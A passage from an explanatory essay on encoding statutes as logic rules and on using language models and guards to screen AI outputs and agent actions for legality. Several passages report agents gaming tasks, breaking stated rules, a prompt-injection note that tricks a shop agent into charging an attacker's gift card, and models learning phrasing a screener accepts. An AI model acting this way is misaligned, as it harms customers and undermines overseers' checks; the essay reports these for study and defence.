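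One way around the problem is to define the vocabulary before the model starts encoding rules. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments from 2024 and early 2025 in which a Georgetown University team used GPT-4o to encode the rules for SNAP, the main American food aid programme, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. When the team asked GPT-4o to find the rules in policy documents by itself, the results varied with the wording of the prompt. So the team wrote a template by hand, with entries such as the income limit for each family size, and had the model fill in the values for six states.

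Without access to the policy documents, GPT-4o got the income and asset limits wrong in every state. It got every citizenship and work requirement right, probably because these differ less between states. Supplying the documents largely fixed the errors in the limits.

The Georgetown team also had GPT-4o write complete eligibility programs. A simple prompt produced unusable code. Detailed instructions worked best, though the output was still only partly correct. Having the model turn the policy into a summary, the summary into pseudocode, and the pseudocode into a program produced code that didn't run. Today's models are much better programmers, so these failures are mostly of historical interest. The missing income limits are still relevant, because a model can't derive this year's limit in Georgia from general knowledge of how food aid works.

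### Consistent rules that misstate the law

A solver can show that a rule set contains no contradictions, but not that it matches the statute's meaning. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which one AI agent wrote a scenario with a yes-or-no question, the rules that answer it and the relevant facts. Four other agents graded the scenario, the format of the rules, the logic and the legal accuracy from 0 to 100. Drafts went back for revision until their average score exceeded 70.

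In one scenario, a manufacturer called SteelForm hires an outside health service to examine its machine operators. SteelForm's personnel department then asks for the underlying data, including anxiety scores and medication. The GDPR generally prohibits processing health data, but Article 9(2)(h) allows health professionals to do so for occupational medicine. Simplified and written in DDL, the agents' encoding amounts to this:

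- h1: health_data ⇒ O(¬process)
- h2: health_data, occupational_medicine ⇒ P(process)
- h2 > h1

The programme serves occupational medicine, so the solver derives that the processing is permitted. These rules contain no contradiction, and both have a basis in Article 9. But the predicates describe the programme as a whole, so the health service's permission also covers the personnel department, which has no right to the data. The encoding needs a variable for who is processing the data:

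- h2′: health_data, health_professional(c), occupational_medicine(c) ⇒ P(process(c))

With h1 changed in the same way, the permission applies to the health service and the ban to the personnel department.

The grading agents had let this error through. Averaging the scores is a weak safeguard, since a draft with three scores of 95 and a zero for legal accuracy would pass with an average of 71.

Other errors led to false blocks. One rule set made a person's right to take her data to a competing service depend on a successful identity check. Legally, she has the right anyway, and the check only delays delivery. Agents also sometimes gamed the task. When the expected answer was "false", an agent could get that answer by extracting no facts, which left the solver with nothing to derive.

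The agents did well when a right or duty, such as the right to take data elsewhere, depended on a short list of explicit conditions. They did badly with absolute rights and with violations that consist of failing to do something. Nguyen and colleagues can't say how common the errors were because their sample was unrepresentative. Of the 400 drafts that passed, reviewers picked 120 with clear facts and little ambiguity.

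### Which check catches which error

No single check would catch all of these mistakes:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax check | A rule that the solver can't read | Any readable rule that is wrong |
| Consistency check | Clashing duties, or a condition that no rule or fact establishes | The SteelForm error |
| Test cases | The missing ban on closing complaints | Situations that nobody thought of |
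| Back-translation | A lost condition, or "may" turned into "must" | Errors that the translator smooths over |
| Comparison of several encodings | A passage with two plausible readings | A mistake that all the encodings share |
| Expert review | A conflict with case law or with the purpose of the law | Small slips in a long list of rules |

Test cases work very well for short clauses. Once there is a complaint, the clause on closing it depends on four yes-or-no conditions, which gives 16 combinations. The ban should hold only when all four answers are no. With the encoding that lacks c1, it never holds, and a reviewer would notice this within minutes. But if the model that wrote the rules also writes the expected answers for the tests, it may put the same misreading into both.

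Back-translation means turning the rules back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the statute. Rules c2 to c5 would translate to "a provider may close a complaint if...", without "only", and a careful reader would notice the omission. A language model exposed to the original clause might restore the "only", so the translator should work from just the rules and the predicate definitions.

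The reviewers of the driving code looked only at conduct that a formula forbids, so they could find formulas that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient. Saha and colleagues present one overly lenient formula as a success. It covers Virginia's rule that drivers must pull over for emergency vehicles and stop as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit. The formula expresses this with "eventually", so a driver who ignores the siren and parks at the roadside half an hour later complies with it. Testing conduct that the formula allows would have exposed the problem.

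Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, searched directly for disagreements between encodings. They had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law. Another language model matched predicates with the same meaning, and a solver listed the cases in which two encodings gave different verdicts. A language model then turned selected cases into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

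Article 5 of the AI Act shows why this is useful. It prohibits AI systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, but exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Two possible readings, simplified here, are:

- A: prohibited ← infers_race ∧ ¬dataset_labelling ∧ ¬law_enforcement
- B: prohibited ← infers_race ∧ ¬dataset_labelling

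Reading A makes law enforcement a separate exemption, while reading B limits the exemption to work on datasets. The solver searches for a case in which exactly one of the two formulas is true, and finds a police system that infers people's race and does more than label a dataset. The models split on whether the Act prohibits such a system, and Vernie and Grabmair found the same split in the legal commentary. A provider using only one model would have received one reading with no sign that it was disputed.

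They also found that encodings with very similar structures could disagree on many cases, so a lawyer who compares two rule sets by eye may miss important differences. There is no benchmark for the step in which a model matches the predicates, and a wrong match can create or hide a disagreement.

### Amendments and court decisions

An encoding that passes every check can become wrong when the law changes. SNAP's income limits change every October. In July 2025, a federal law also changed the programme's work requirements and its rules for non-citizens, the two categories in which GPT-4o had scored 100% a few months earlier. The Georgetown team advises keeping the source documents current and having the model cite a source for each rule.

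When a legislature amends a paragraph, the programmer has to find every rule that depends on it, including rules for other parts of the statute that refer to it. This is much easier if each rule is labeled with the number and version of its paragraph. The programmer can then rerun the old test cases. A lawyer should be able to explain any changed verdict by pointing to the amendment. If not, the update probably introduced an error.

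Court decisions are harder to keep up with because they can change what a provision means without changing its wording. Comparing versions of the text won't show, for example, that a court has started to treat research and study separately, so somebody has to follow the case law and know which rules it affects.

Australia's "robodebt" system shows how expensive misreading the law can be. It averaged people's yearly income to decide whether they had been overpaid welfare, then demanded repayment. As Research Features explains, two sections of the Social Security Act set conditions for raising a debt, and earlier case law required strong evidence that they were met. Averages are poor evidence when income varies from week to week. The government raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts, and a class action led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

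Tests based on the government's reading would not have revealed the error, because the program did what its designers intended. A written record of that reading, with the cases that supported or contradicted it, would have given a reviewer something specific to challenge. If a court rejects an interpretation, the provider can also use such a record to find every rule that relies on it.

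## Deciding whether an output falls under a legal term

A program that encodes section 86a perfectly can still misclassify a history worksheet, because the solver doesn't process the worksheet itself. It takes only the values of the four predicates ("symbol", "public", "purpose" and "opposition") as input, and another component, usually a language model, has to supply them.

### Open texture

Some of these answers are hard even for a judge to give. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the word doesn't settle whether the rule also covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of law. A general term has a core of plain cases, surrounded by others that its wording leaves undecided.

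Hart thought that lawmakers can't avoid this because they can't foresee every situation. Since they never thought about toy cars, they never decided how much peace in the park to give up for the children's fun. Whoever applies the rule to a toy car has to make that choice, and can't settle it by examining the car more closely.

The German social adequacy clause protects acts that "serve" teaching, among other purposes. A worksheet that shows a propaganda poster from the 1930s and has pupils analyse it is a core case. Small changes move it towards the edge:

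- The swastika decorates the margin of a maths worksheet.
- The symbol fills the whole page, with one history question in small print underneath.
- A political group wants the original worksheet for a members' training evening.

A lawyer could judge these sheets by the user's intent, by what a reader would learn from them, or by both, and the results may differ. The clause also covers "similar purposes", a deliberately open-ended phrase.

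"Public" has a core and an edge too. German courts generally treat a use as public if a larger group of people without personal ties to each other could perceive the symbol. By that test, a reply in a private chat isn't public, because one person sees it. But a thousand users might each receive the same image in a separate chat, and the wording doesn't settle whether a thousand private replies add up to a public use. (Section 86a also covers distributing a symbol, which the simplified formula leaves out and which raises a similar question.)

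Encoding the rule moves this uncertainty into the model's answers without reducing it. A model that must answer yes or no on whether a purpose requirement is met will pick one even where the law is unsettled, and the solver then treats that answer as a fact. The programmer can at least allow a third answer, "doubtful", and treat it like an unknown fact, so that the screener escalates the output if the verdict depends on it.

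A vague predicate such as "serves teaching" can be replaced with narrower ones that a model can probably apply quite reliably, such as whether a sheet contains tasks for pupils or whether its text explains the symbol. However, somebody then has to write a rule that combines these answers into "serves teaching", and that rule is an interpretation of the statute. The solver also needs more answers, each of which can be wrong.

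### How errors add up

Suppose a screener uses eight predicates, and a language model answers each one correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all eight answers are correct is

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

The model therefore gets at least one answer wrong for more than a fifth of outputs. To get all eight right 97% of the time, it would have to answer each one correctly 99.6% of the time. By the same arithmetic, replacing one predicate with three narrower ones that must all be right improves accuracy only if the model gets each of them right at least 99% of the time, since 0.99³ ≈ 0.97.

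Real errors are seldom independent. A model that mistakes satire for a serious statement will probably get several predicates wrong at once. The errors are then concentrated in fewer outputs, and more outputs have none. In the extreme case, all eight answers are wrong on the same 3% of outputs and the other 97% have no errors. If instead no two errors fall on the same output, only 1 − 8 × 0.03 = 76% have no errors. The 78% for independent errors is thus close to the worst case. However, correlation also means that asking the model again catches fewer mistakes, because it may well repeat the misreading.

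Many errors are also harmless, because the verdict stays the same. The formula for section 86a derives a ban only if "symbol" and "public" are true and "purpose" and "opposition" are false. With independent answers that are each correct 97% of the time, the chance of a wrong verdict varies a lot between outputs:

| Output | What produces a wrong verdict | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swastika stickers for the street | any wrong answer | 11.5% (false approval) |
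| History worksheet for a class | "purpose" wrong, the other three right | 2.7% (false block) |
| Soup recipe in a private chat | "symbol" and "public" wrong, the other two right | 0.08% (false block) |

When a ban applies only if many conditions all hold, screening tends to produce false approvals, because wrongly judging any one condition unmet is enough to clear an unlawful output. When any one of several conditions is enough to trigger the ban, screening tends to produce false rejections instead.

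The share of unlawful outputs also affects how many blocks are mistaken. If 990 of the 1,000 swastika worksheets in the earlier example are lawful because they serve teaching and ten have no excuse, the screener would falsely block about 27 of the lawful ones and pass about one of the unlawful ones. Roughly three quarters of its blocks would be mistakes, even though every predicate is 97% accurate.

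### Language models and German hate speech law

The 97% is an assumption, and for some legal terms it is far too high. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, is a good test. Its first variant requires an attack, such as inciting hatred or calling for violence, against a protected group or a member of one, in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace.

Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall tested models on this provision in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (2025). Some prompts gave only the title of the provision, others gave the statutory text, and the most detailed ones divided the offence into separate questions. The models fell well short of legal experts with every type of prompt. Models given only abstract legal information often contradicted themselves. Models given concrete information identified the targeted groups reasonably well but struggled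 to classify the conduct, for instance to decide whether a post incites hatred.

Much older classifiers had a similar weakness. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), Zufall and colleagues trained separate classifiers for the elements of the offence and measured them with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Classifiers that detected whether a post targets a group, and whether nationality, race, religion or ethnicity defines that group, scored between 0.71 and 0.83, but the classifier for inciting hatred scored no more than 0.11. A decision tree that combined their answers scored 0.42 on whether a post was punishable, hardly better than the 0.39 of a classifier that predicted this directly.

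A newer experiment gives stronger evidence for asking separate questions. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) wrote section 130(1) as a logic tree. A language model answers yes or no at each end point, using a short summary of the relevant commentaries and court decisions, and the program combines the answers. Building the tree took a legal researcher about three hours, and refining it on some 50 practice cases took another four or five.

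One post in the dataset calls for the extermination of "German potatoes". Assessing it requires knowing that "potato" is a derogatory term for Germans and that section 130(1) can protect a majority. Under von Cossel's reading, the post contains a call for violence and has a protected target, but it still isn't punishable. Because Germans are the majority in Germany, the post doesn't meet the third element, which requires that it be suited to disturbing the public peace.

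The comparison below covers 868 posts. In the "single prompt" condition, the model received the same legal material and judged the whole offence step by step, but no program enforced the logic.

| Model | Violations caught, logic tree | Flags that were correct, logic tree | Violations caught, single prompt | Flags that were correct, single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 86% | 69% | 49% |
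| GPT-4o | 84% | 83% | 99% | 34% |
| o1 | 82% | 80% | 100% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91% | 48% | 93% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 75% | 94% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 73% | 100% | 29% |

The logic tree greatly reduced false alarms. With a single prompt, the models tended to flag anything offensive, including Holocaust denial, which a different paragraph of section 130 covers. But five of the six models missed more violations with the tree, as is mathematically expected for a ban whose conditions must all hold. GPT-5 mini missed 86% of violations, because a single mistaken "no" at a required point cleared a post.

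These figures probably overstate how well the method works. They cover only the 868 posts on which two lay annotators agreed. Von Cossel excluded the 132 posts on which they disagreed, probably the ones where open texture matters most. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o with the tree still caught eight of the nine violations, but only 62% of its flags were correct. Nine violations are too few for firm conclusions. Von Cossel also works for the company that sells the method, and the models are now old.

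Defamation law produces similar difficulties. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) tested newer models on sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, using 3,263 German tweets. An existing annotation scheme divides the offences into six yes-or-no decisions: whether a post targets a person or specific group, whether it is disparaging, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and three more that weigh freedom of expression against the right to honour.

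Asking about each decision separately worked best for three of the four open-weight models. Even in their best set-ups, the four models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant posts. Gemma-4 26B, the best overall, caught 74%, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. Its best F1 score, averaged over the punishable and the non-punishable posts, was 0.73. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 when given only the titles of the provisions and 0.72 when given the six decisions and worked examples. All the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off, which probably lowered their scores.

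Gnadt and colleagues recommend such models for sorting posts before human review and advise against letting them decide alone. Under their annotation scheme, the assessment of a post that makes a factual claim stops at the third decision, because the text alone isn't enough for any model to establish whether the claim is true. The assessment of Google's overview about the Munich publishing house would have stopped there too.

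### Narrow questions and logical verdicts

Legal terms in contracts are often more precise than "inciting hatred". Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, present a system from Fujitsu's research arm that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's playbook, its internal guide to acceptable contract terms. One playbook rule concerns confidential information that somebody discloses orally and then confirms in writing. The company objects if the contract allows more than ten days for the confirmation. PolicyGuard turns this rule into true-or-false questions, which in simplified form are:

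1. Does the clause cover oral disclosures?
2. Does it require written confirmation?
3. Is the deadline ten days or less?

For a clause with a 30-day deadline, the language model returns true, true and false and cites the supporting text. The Z3 solver then applies the rule and reports a violation. The language model never assesses whether the contract complies.

The researchers tested 95 playbook rules on five contracts, and the company's lawyers verified the correct answer for each of the 475 rule-contract pairs. PolicyGuard, with GPT-4.1 answering its questions, was right in 93.4% of cases, compared with 75.8% when GPT-4.1 judged compliance directly. Approving everything would have been right in 86.5% of cases. Direct judgment scored lower than that mainly because it flagged too many acceptable clauses. Across ten runs, 97% of PolicyGuard's decisions were identical.

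Clearer rules produced nearly half of this improvement without a solver. Malik and colleagues also had the model judge directly from the original playbook text together with a version that spelled out the exact condition for each violation, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% (averaged over ten runs). The rest of the gain comes from the narrow questions and the solver together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

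Before a rule goes into use, PolicyGuard checks that the rule flags a contract passage written to violate it. This check exposes rules that miss violations, but not rules that flag acceptable clauses.

Some facts in a text can be checked without a language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system for writing reports on damaged medical devices. HAIMEDA compares the generated report with the source data, using a different method for each type of content. A program compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly. It accepts a date reformatted from 2024-11-03 to 03.11.2024, but flags an identifier changed from BF-1HTJ0 to BF-1HTJO, where the letter O has replaced the final zero.

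HAIMEDA checks free text by converting sentences to vectors (lists of numbers that reflect their meaning) and measuring how close each generated statement is to the source. It detected over 83% of made-up dates, numbers and similar details, and 72% of fabrications in free text. Similarity is a weak test for legal purposes because "the operator caused the damage" and "the operator did not cause the damage" are very similar sentences. A person therefore reviews the unresolved cases.

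HAIMEDA also uses logic before the language model writes anything. It checks whether the input is sufficient, accepting either of two combinations:

ready ← device_type ∧ serial_number ∧ category

ready ← category ∧ damage_description ∧ party

If neither holds, the system doesn't generate the text. Making sure the facts are available beforehand seems more reliable than trying to detect the model's invented facts afterwards.

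The Munich judges thought that Google could check its overviews in a similar way, by comparing them with the linked pages. Checking whether a source supports a claim is easier than checking whether the claim is true, but a supported claim can still be false because the source may be wrong.

### Text and tool calls

An AI agent that cancels flights or deletes records does so through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "cancel_ticket(ticket_id)". A program can look up that ticket's owner and departure time in a database without interpreting any prose. For the online shop's agent in the erasure example, a program can likewise check the shop's records to see whether a document is an invoice and how old it is.

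How many rules can a program enforce in this way? Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a study first released in April 2026, examined the rules for agents in three benchmarks (standard test sets). They called a rule symbolically enforceable if ordinary program code could apply it without a language model's judgment:

| Agent | Rules in scope | Enforceable by code |
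| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

All but five of the 93 enforceable rules need only simple checks, such as whether the customer cancelling a ticket owns it. The 74% figure is not an estimate for agents in general, because Hong and colleagues chose two benchmarks whose rules were precise enough to verify. Of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed, 85% had no such rules. They also had language models write the rules for the medical assistant.

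The remaining quarter includes rules about tone, made-up information and the order of steps in a conversation. Some involve open texture. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a rule that a program could enforce instead, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This removes the open texture by changing the rule, so a customer who writes "I want money for the delay" gets nothing.

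In the experiments, the agents received all the rules in their instructions and still broke some that code could enforce. GPT-5 did so in 20% to 23% of ordinary tasks, depending on the benchmark. Enforcing the rules in code reduced this to zero, which was inevitable because the same checks defined and blocked the violations. Enforcement didn't make the agents less useful. With it, GPT-5 completed 72% of in-car tasks, up from 59%, and 67% of medical records tasks, also up from 59%. Its completion rate on airline tasks went from 68% to 70%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. A blocked agent receives an explanation and can try a permitted alternative.

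Even these checks can depend on a model's answer. To verify who owns a ticket, Hong and colleagues added a user-identity field to the cancellation command, but the agent fills in that field. An attacker who manipulates the agent could therefore get it to enter the owner's identity.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by taking the facts from the application's own database and a log of earlier events. In one example, an attacker plants a note containing an instruction to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card and a claim that the customer has approved. A shop's agent relies on the note and proposes the payment. LeanGuard denies it because the log contains no confirmation from the customer and the card isn't on the customer's account. It also denies a call if necessary data is missing or malformed. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean, a proof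 assistant, that LeanGuard's decisions match the formal meaning of its policy language. The guarantee holds only if the database is correct and every important call goes through the check.

They tested five small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on customer-service tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 state-changing calls that the formal policy forbids. With it, they executed none. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it when the agent was told why a call had failed. A language model acting as judge still found breaches of the full written policy in 6.5% of the guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. The judge can be wrong, but it also checked rules that nobody had formalized.

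A second test, in which attackers tried to misuse the agents, shows that a strict policy can also block legitimate work. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had permission only to read data in this test, so LeanGuard blocked every legitimate task that required changing something.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to reduce the work of writing such checks. Hong and colleagues had hand-coded 23 of the medical assistant's 88 rules. Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the whole policy into Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what. A program checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, and another language model compared the translation with the original text. They also added rules that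 a model had copied from Hong and colleagues' program code.

The Cedar rules covered more of the policy than the handwritten checks. When replayed on recorded runs, they blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record, including runs with harmless tasks. The agents may have broken rules in these runs, since two of the rules that fired most often require an agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before each change. But a program that blocked every change would have scored 100%. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many legitimate tasks the agents could still complete, so their results show broad coverage but not accuracy.

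All of these systems enforce company policies or rules written for a benchmark, and none was tested on a statute. A company can rewrite its own rule until a program can check it, as with the word "compensation", but a provider can't amend a statute such as section 86a. The provider can adopt a stricter rule of its own, such as no swastikas at all, but that rule would block the history worksheet.

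Statutes that govern an agent's actions will probably contain some terms that can be decided from stored data and others that can't. For example, a shop's database contains the age of an invoice, which is decisive under German tax law. But deciding whether the shop still "needs" a customer's data under the GDPR requires knowledge of its business that isn't in the database.

### Perfect guards and decidable policies

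*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) gives a theorem on when a screener can avoid both false approvals and false blocks. The paper defines a policy as the set of forbidden outputs and calls it decidable if some algorithm correctly classifies every possible text as forbidden or permitted. If a language model can produce every finite text, a program that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

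If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the perfect guard. Conversely, given a perfect guard, an algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden. It searches through all prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that makes the model produce the text. The search always ends because the model can produce every text. The algorithm then runs the guard on the result, and the guard's verdict is the answer.

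A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a certain harmful action is undecidable, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would perform that action. For an undecidable policy, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

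A guard can still be very accurate, because the theorem sets no lower bound on the average error. For any pattern of use, some finite list of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passed the permitted texts on this list and blocked everything else would never approve a forbidden text, and it would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. For an undecidable policy, no general method can compile such lists, so knowing that the guard exists doesn't tell anyone how to build it. Real chatbots also limit the length of their answers, so the number of possible outputs is finite, and every policy on a finite set is decidable.

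A low average error rate offers less protection against attackers, who can rephrase a request until the screener makes one of its rare mistakes. A provider therefore has to test the screener against such users separately.

The theorem is less restrictive for actions. A program that sees every action an agent attempts and can stop each one can enforce a list of forbidden actions perfectly, even if nobody could predict the agent's behavior from its code. The online shop can therefore check each deletion as the agent attempts it instead of trying to judge the agent's plan in advance.

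Open texture is a different problem from undecidability. Amer and colleagues assume that the set of forbidden outputs is fixed, but the law may not have settled whether that set includes a maths worksheet with a swastika in the margin. Until a court decides, a provider has to rely on its own documented reading of the law and escalate the outputs whose verdict depends on that reading.

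## Letting a language model judge legality directly

Instead of using predicates, a provider could give a language model the worksheet and section 86a and ask whether the worksheet is lawful in Germany. Many of the mistakes in the previous sections arose in translating statutes into rules and outputs into predicates, which is unnecessary when the model reads both as ordinary text.

### The case for direct judgment

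Legality often depends on purpose and context. If a swastika decorates the margin of a maths worksheet, a solver needs a yes or no for "teaching", while a language model can weigh the size of the symbol, the tasks on the sheet and the user's stated reason. With the full text of section 86a in its prompt, the model can also apply parts of the law that a programmer left out of the one-line formula, such as the ban on distributing symbols.

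Direct judgment also saves the cost of encoding. If a legislature amends a statute, the provider can put the new text into the prompt on the day it takes effect. (It still has to choose the right country's text, since models tend to infer the country from the language of the question.)

A provider can also improve its screener by replacing the model. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article, notes that models' standings on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, largely follow their general capabilities. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark from October, shows how much the choice of model matters. It tests for two opposite faults, applying a rule too rigidly and using discretion without a basis in law, and compares each judgment with reference answers for both faults and for the preferred judgment:

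| Model | Closest to the preferred judgment | Closest to rigid rule application | Closest to ungrounded discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The margins of error for the preferred judgment are four to nine points, so the gap between the strongest and weakest models is far too large to be due to chance. The benchmark tests judgments on legal cases, not the screening of AI outputs, but its results suggest that the failures of older or smaller models are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

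### Statutes in the prompt and debates about them

In the simplest form of direct judgment, the prompt contains the legal text, the output to be screened and a question, and the model generates reasoning followed by a verdict. This works for section 86a, which is short. For a large body of law, a provider can add retrieval, in which a program splits the legal texts into passages, converts them to vectors, and puts the passages closest in meaning to the case into the prompt.

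Retrieval can help a lot. In *JusticeAxis*, adding an agent that searches legal sources raised Qwen3.8-27B's share of preferred judgments from 55% to 80%. The share of ungrounded judgments fell from 30% to 2%, while the share of rigid ones rose from 15% to 18%.

Retrieval can also mislead a model. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. On the multiple-choice questions of the 2025 exam, a simple retrieval system raised GPT-4.1's score from 72% to 84% but lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's from 64% to 54%. With a more elaborate system, which had worked best on earlier exams, GPT-4.1 scored only 74%. The researchers found that similarity search sometimes returned provisions from an unrelated statute because they used the same vocabulary.

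Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, add a debate to retrieval. A language model in the role of attacker argues that an output violates the retrieved rules or could cause harm. Another, the defender, looks for exemptions, such as research or education, and for reasons why harm is unlikely. After two rounds, a judge model scores the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each, and a program adds the scores:

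- 2 or 3: safe
- 4: borderline
- 5 or 6: unsafe

This scale suits general safety better than law. Suppose the judge gives the sheet of swastika stickers a 3 for regulatory threat, because section 86a clearly forbids it, and a 1 for practical threat, because stickers injure nobody. The total is 4, so the offence is rated borderline. A provider that wanted to screen for legality would have to use only the regulatory score.

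CourtGuard's best version averaged 87% accuracy on a set of safety benchmarks. WildGuard, a classifier trained for this purpose, reached 86%, as did a Llama model that reasoned without any policy text or debate. The choice of policy documents seems to have mattered more than the length of the debate. On one benchmark, adding OpenAI's usage policies to a general safety standard raised accuracy from 84% to 89% with the same two-round debate. On that benchmark, one round did as well as two.

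The strongest result for direct judgment is that CourtGuard applied a new policy without any training. When the researchers replaced its safety rules with Wikipedia's vandalism policy, it classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for the underlying model alone.

CourtGuard also judged 33 privacy and copyright cases using two articles of the GDPR and the EU's 2001 copyright directive. A legal expert agreed with it in 31 of them (93.9%). But the expert reviewed CourtGuard's verdict and reasoning instead of deciding each case first, so a persuasive explanation may have swayed the result. Even without that problem, agreement in 31 of 33 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 98%.

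### Training a model on legal provisions

A provider can also train a model specifically to judge legality. *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) first arranged the EU's AI Act and the GDPR as trees, with chapters branching into articles, then single clauses. For every path from the root to a clause, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one scenario that the law prohibits and one that it permits. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, and the researchers kept half of them for testing.

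They then trained the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning on the other half. In a further stage, the model generated five answers to each case and received a reward for each one. An answer in the required format earned 10/9 if its verdict was right and 1/9 if it was wrong. An answer in any other format earned nothing. The finished model is called Compliance Reasoner:

| Model | AI Act | GDPR |
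| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance Reasoner | 66.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Context Reasoner | 57.2% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.3% | 48.2% |

Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, did no better than chance, which is 50%. Some of the same researchers had earlier used rewards to train a model called Context Reasoner to reason about legal compliance in context. It did worse here than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size without that training, which scored 59.7% and 66.4%. Hu and colleagues say earlier work of this kind concentrated on courtroom disputes, which may explain why it transferred badly to everyday uses of AI.

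DeepSeek generated the cases and their labels, yet it recovered only 59% of the labels for the AI Act. Either it judges poorly, or many of the cases lack the facts that would justify the label. Three PhD students rated a sample of the cases as matching the law very well, but no lawyers decided the cases independently. Some of Compliance Reasoner's improvement may therefore come from learning how DeepSeek writes cases labeled "prohibited". Training also makes direct judgment less flexible, since an amendment to the law may require new cases and retraining.

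### The letter and the spirit of the law

Kolt and colleagues propose that a model judging legality in free-form reasoning use lawyers' methods to handle terms that the law leaves open. In their example, an AI system is instructed to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts. The system could look for similar cases that have already been decided, consider what the instruction is meant to protect, or use canons of interpretation, which are conventions for reading legal texts.

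All of these methods would apply to the swastika in the margin of the maths worksheet. A model could ask whether the symbol "serves" teaching in the ordinary sense of the word, compare the sheet with decided cases, or consider that the legislature wanted to make the symbol taboo, which counts against using it as decoration. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares chatbots with judges at greater length and describes alignment researchers who already use collections of past decisions to guide models. Kolt and colleagues are more cautious and write that AI systems can't yet make the complex value judgments that good analogies require.

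O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law because they consider law a more objective and democratic standard than human values. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that this approach faces a dilemma. An agent that follows the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which requires moral and social reasoning and so brings back the disagreements about values that the law was supposed to settle.

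The airline rule from the previous section shows how applying a rule literally can fail. If an agent may offer compensation only when the customer types the word "compensation", an agent trained to end complaints quickly could tell every customer to type it.

This danger is smaller for a screener than for an agent, because a screener has no task of its own that the law obstructs. But it returns if the provider trains its chatbot to produce outputs that the screener passes, because the chatbot can then learn whatever phrasing the screener accepts.

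The other half of the dilemma seems overstated, because inferring a statute's purpose is narrower than deciding what would be good. A German judge who considers the ban on swastikas unwise still has to apply it, and can find its purpose in legislative records and earlier judgments. When these sources don't settle a new case, somebody has to make a value judgment. Formal rules don't avoid this, since a programmer who encodes "serves teaching" also makes a value judgment.

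### Grading answers and deciding cases

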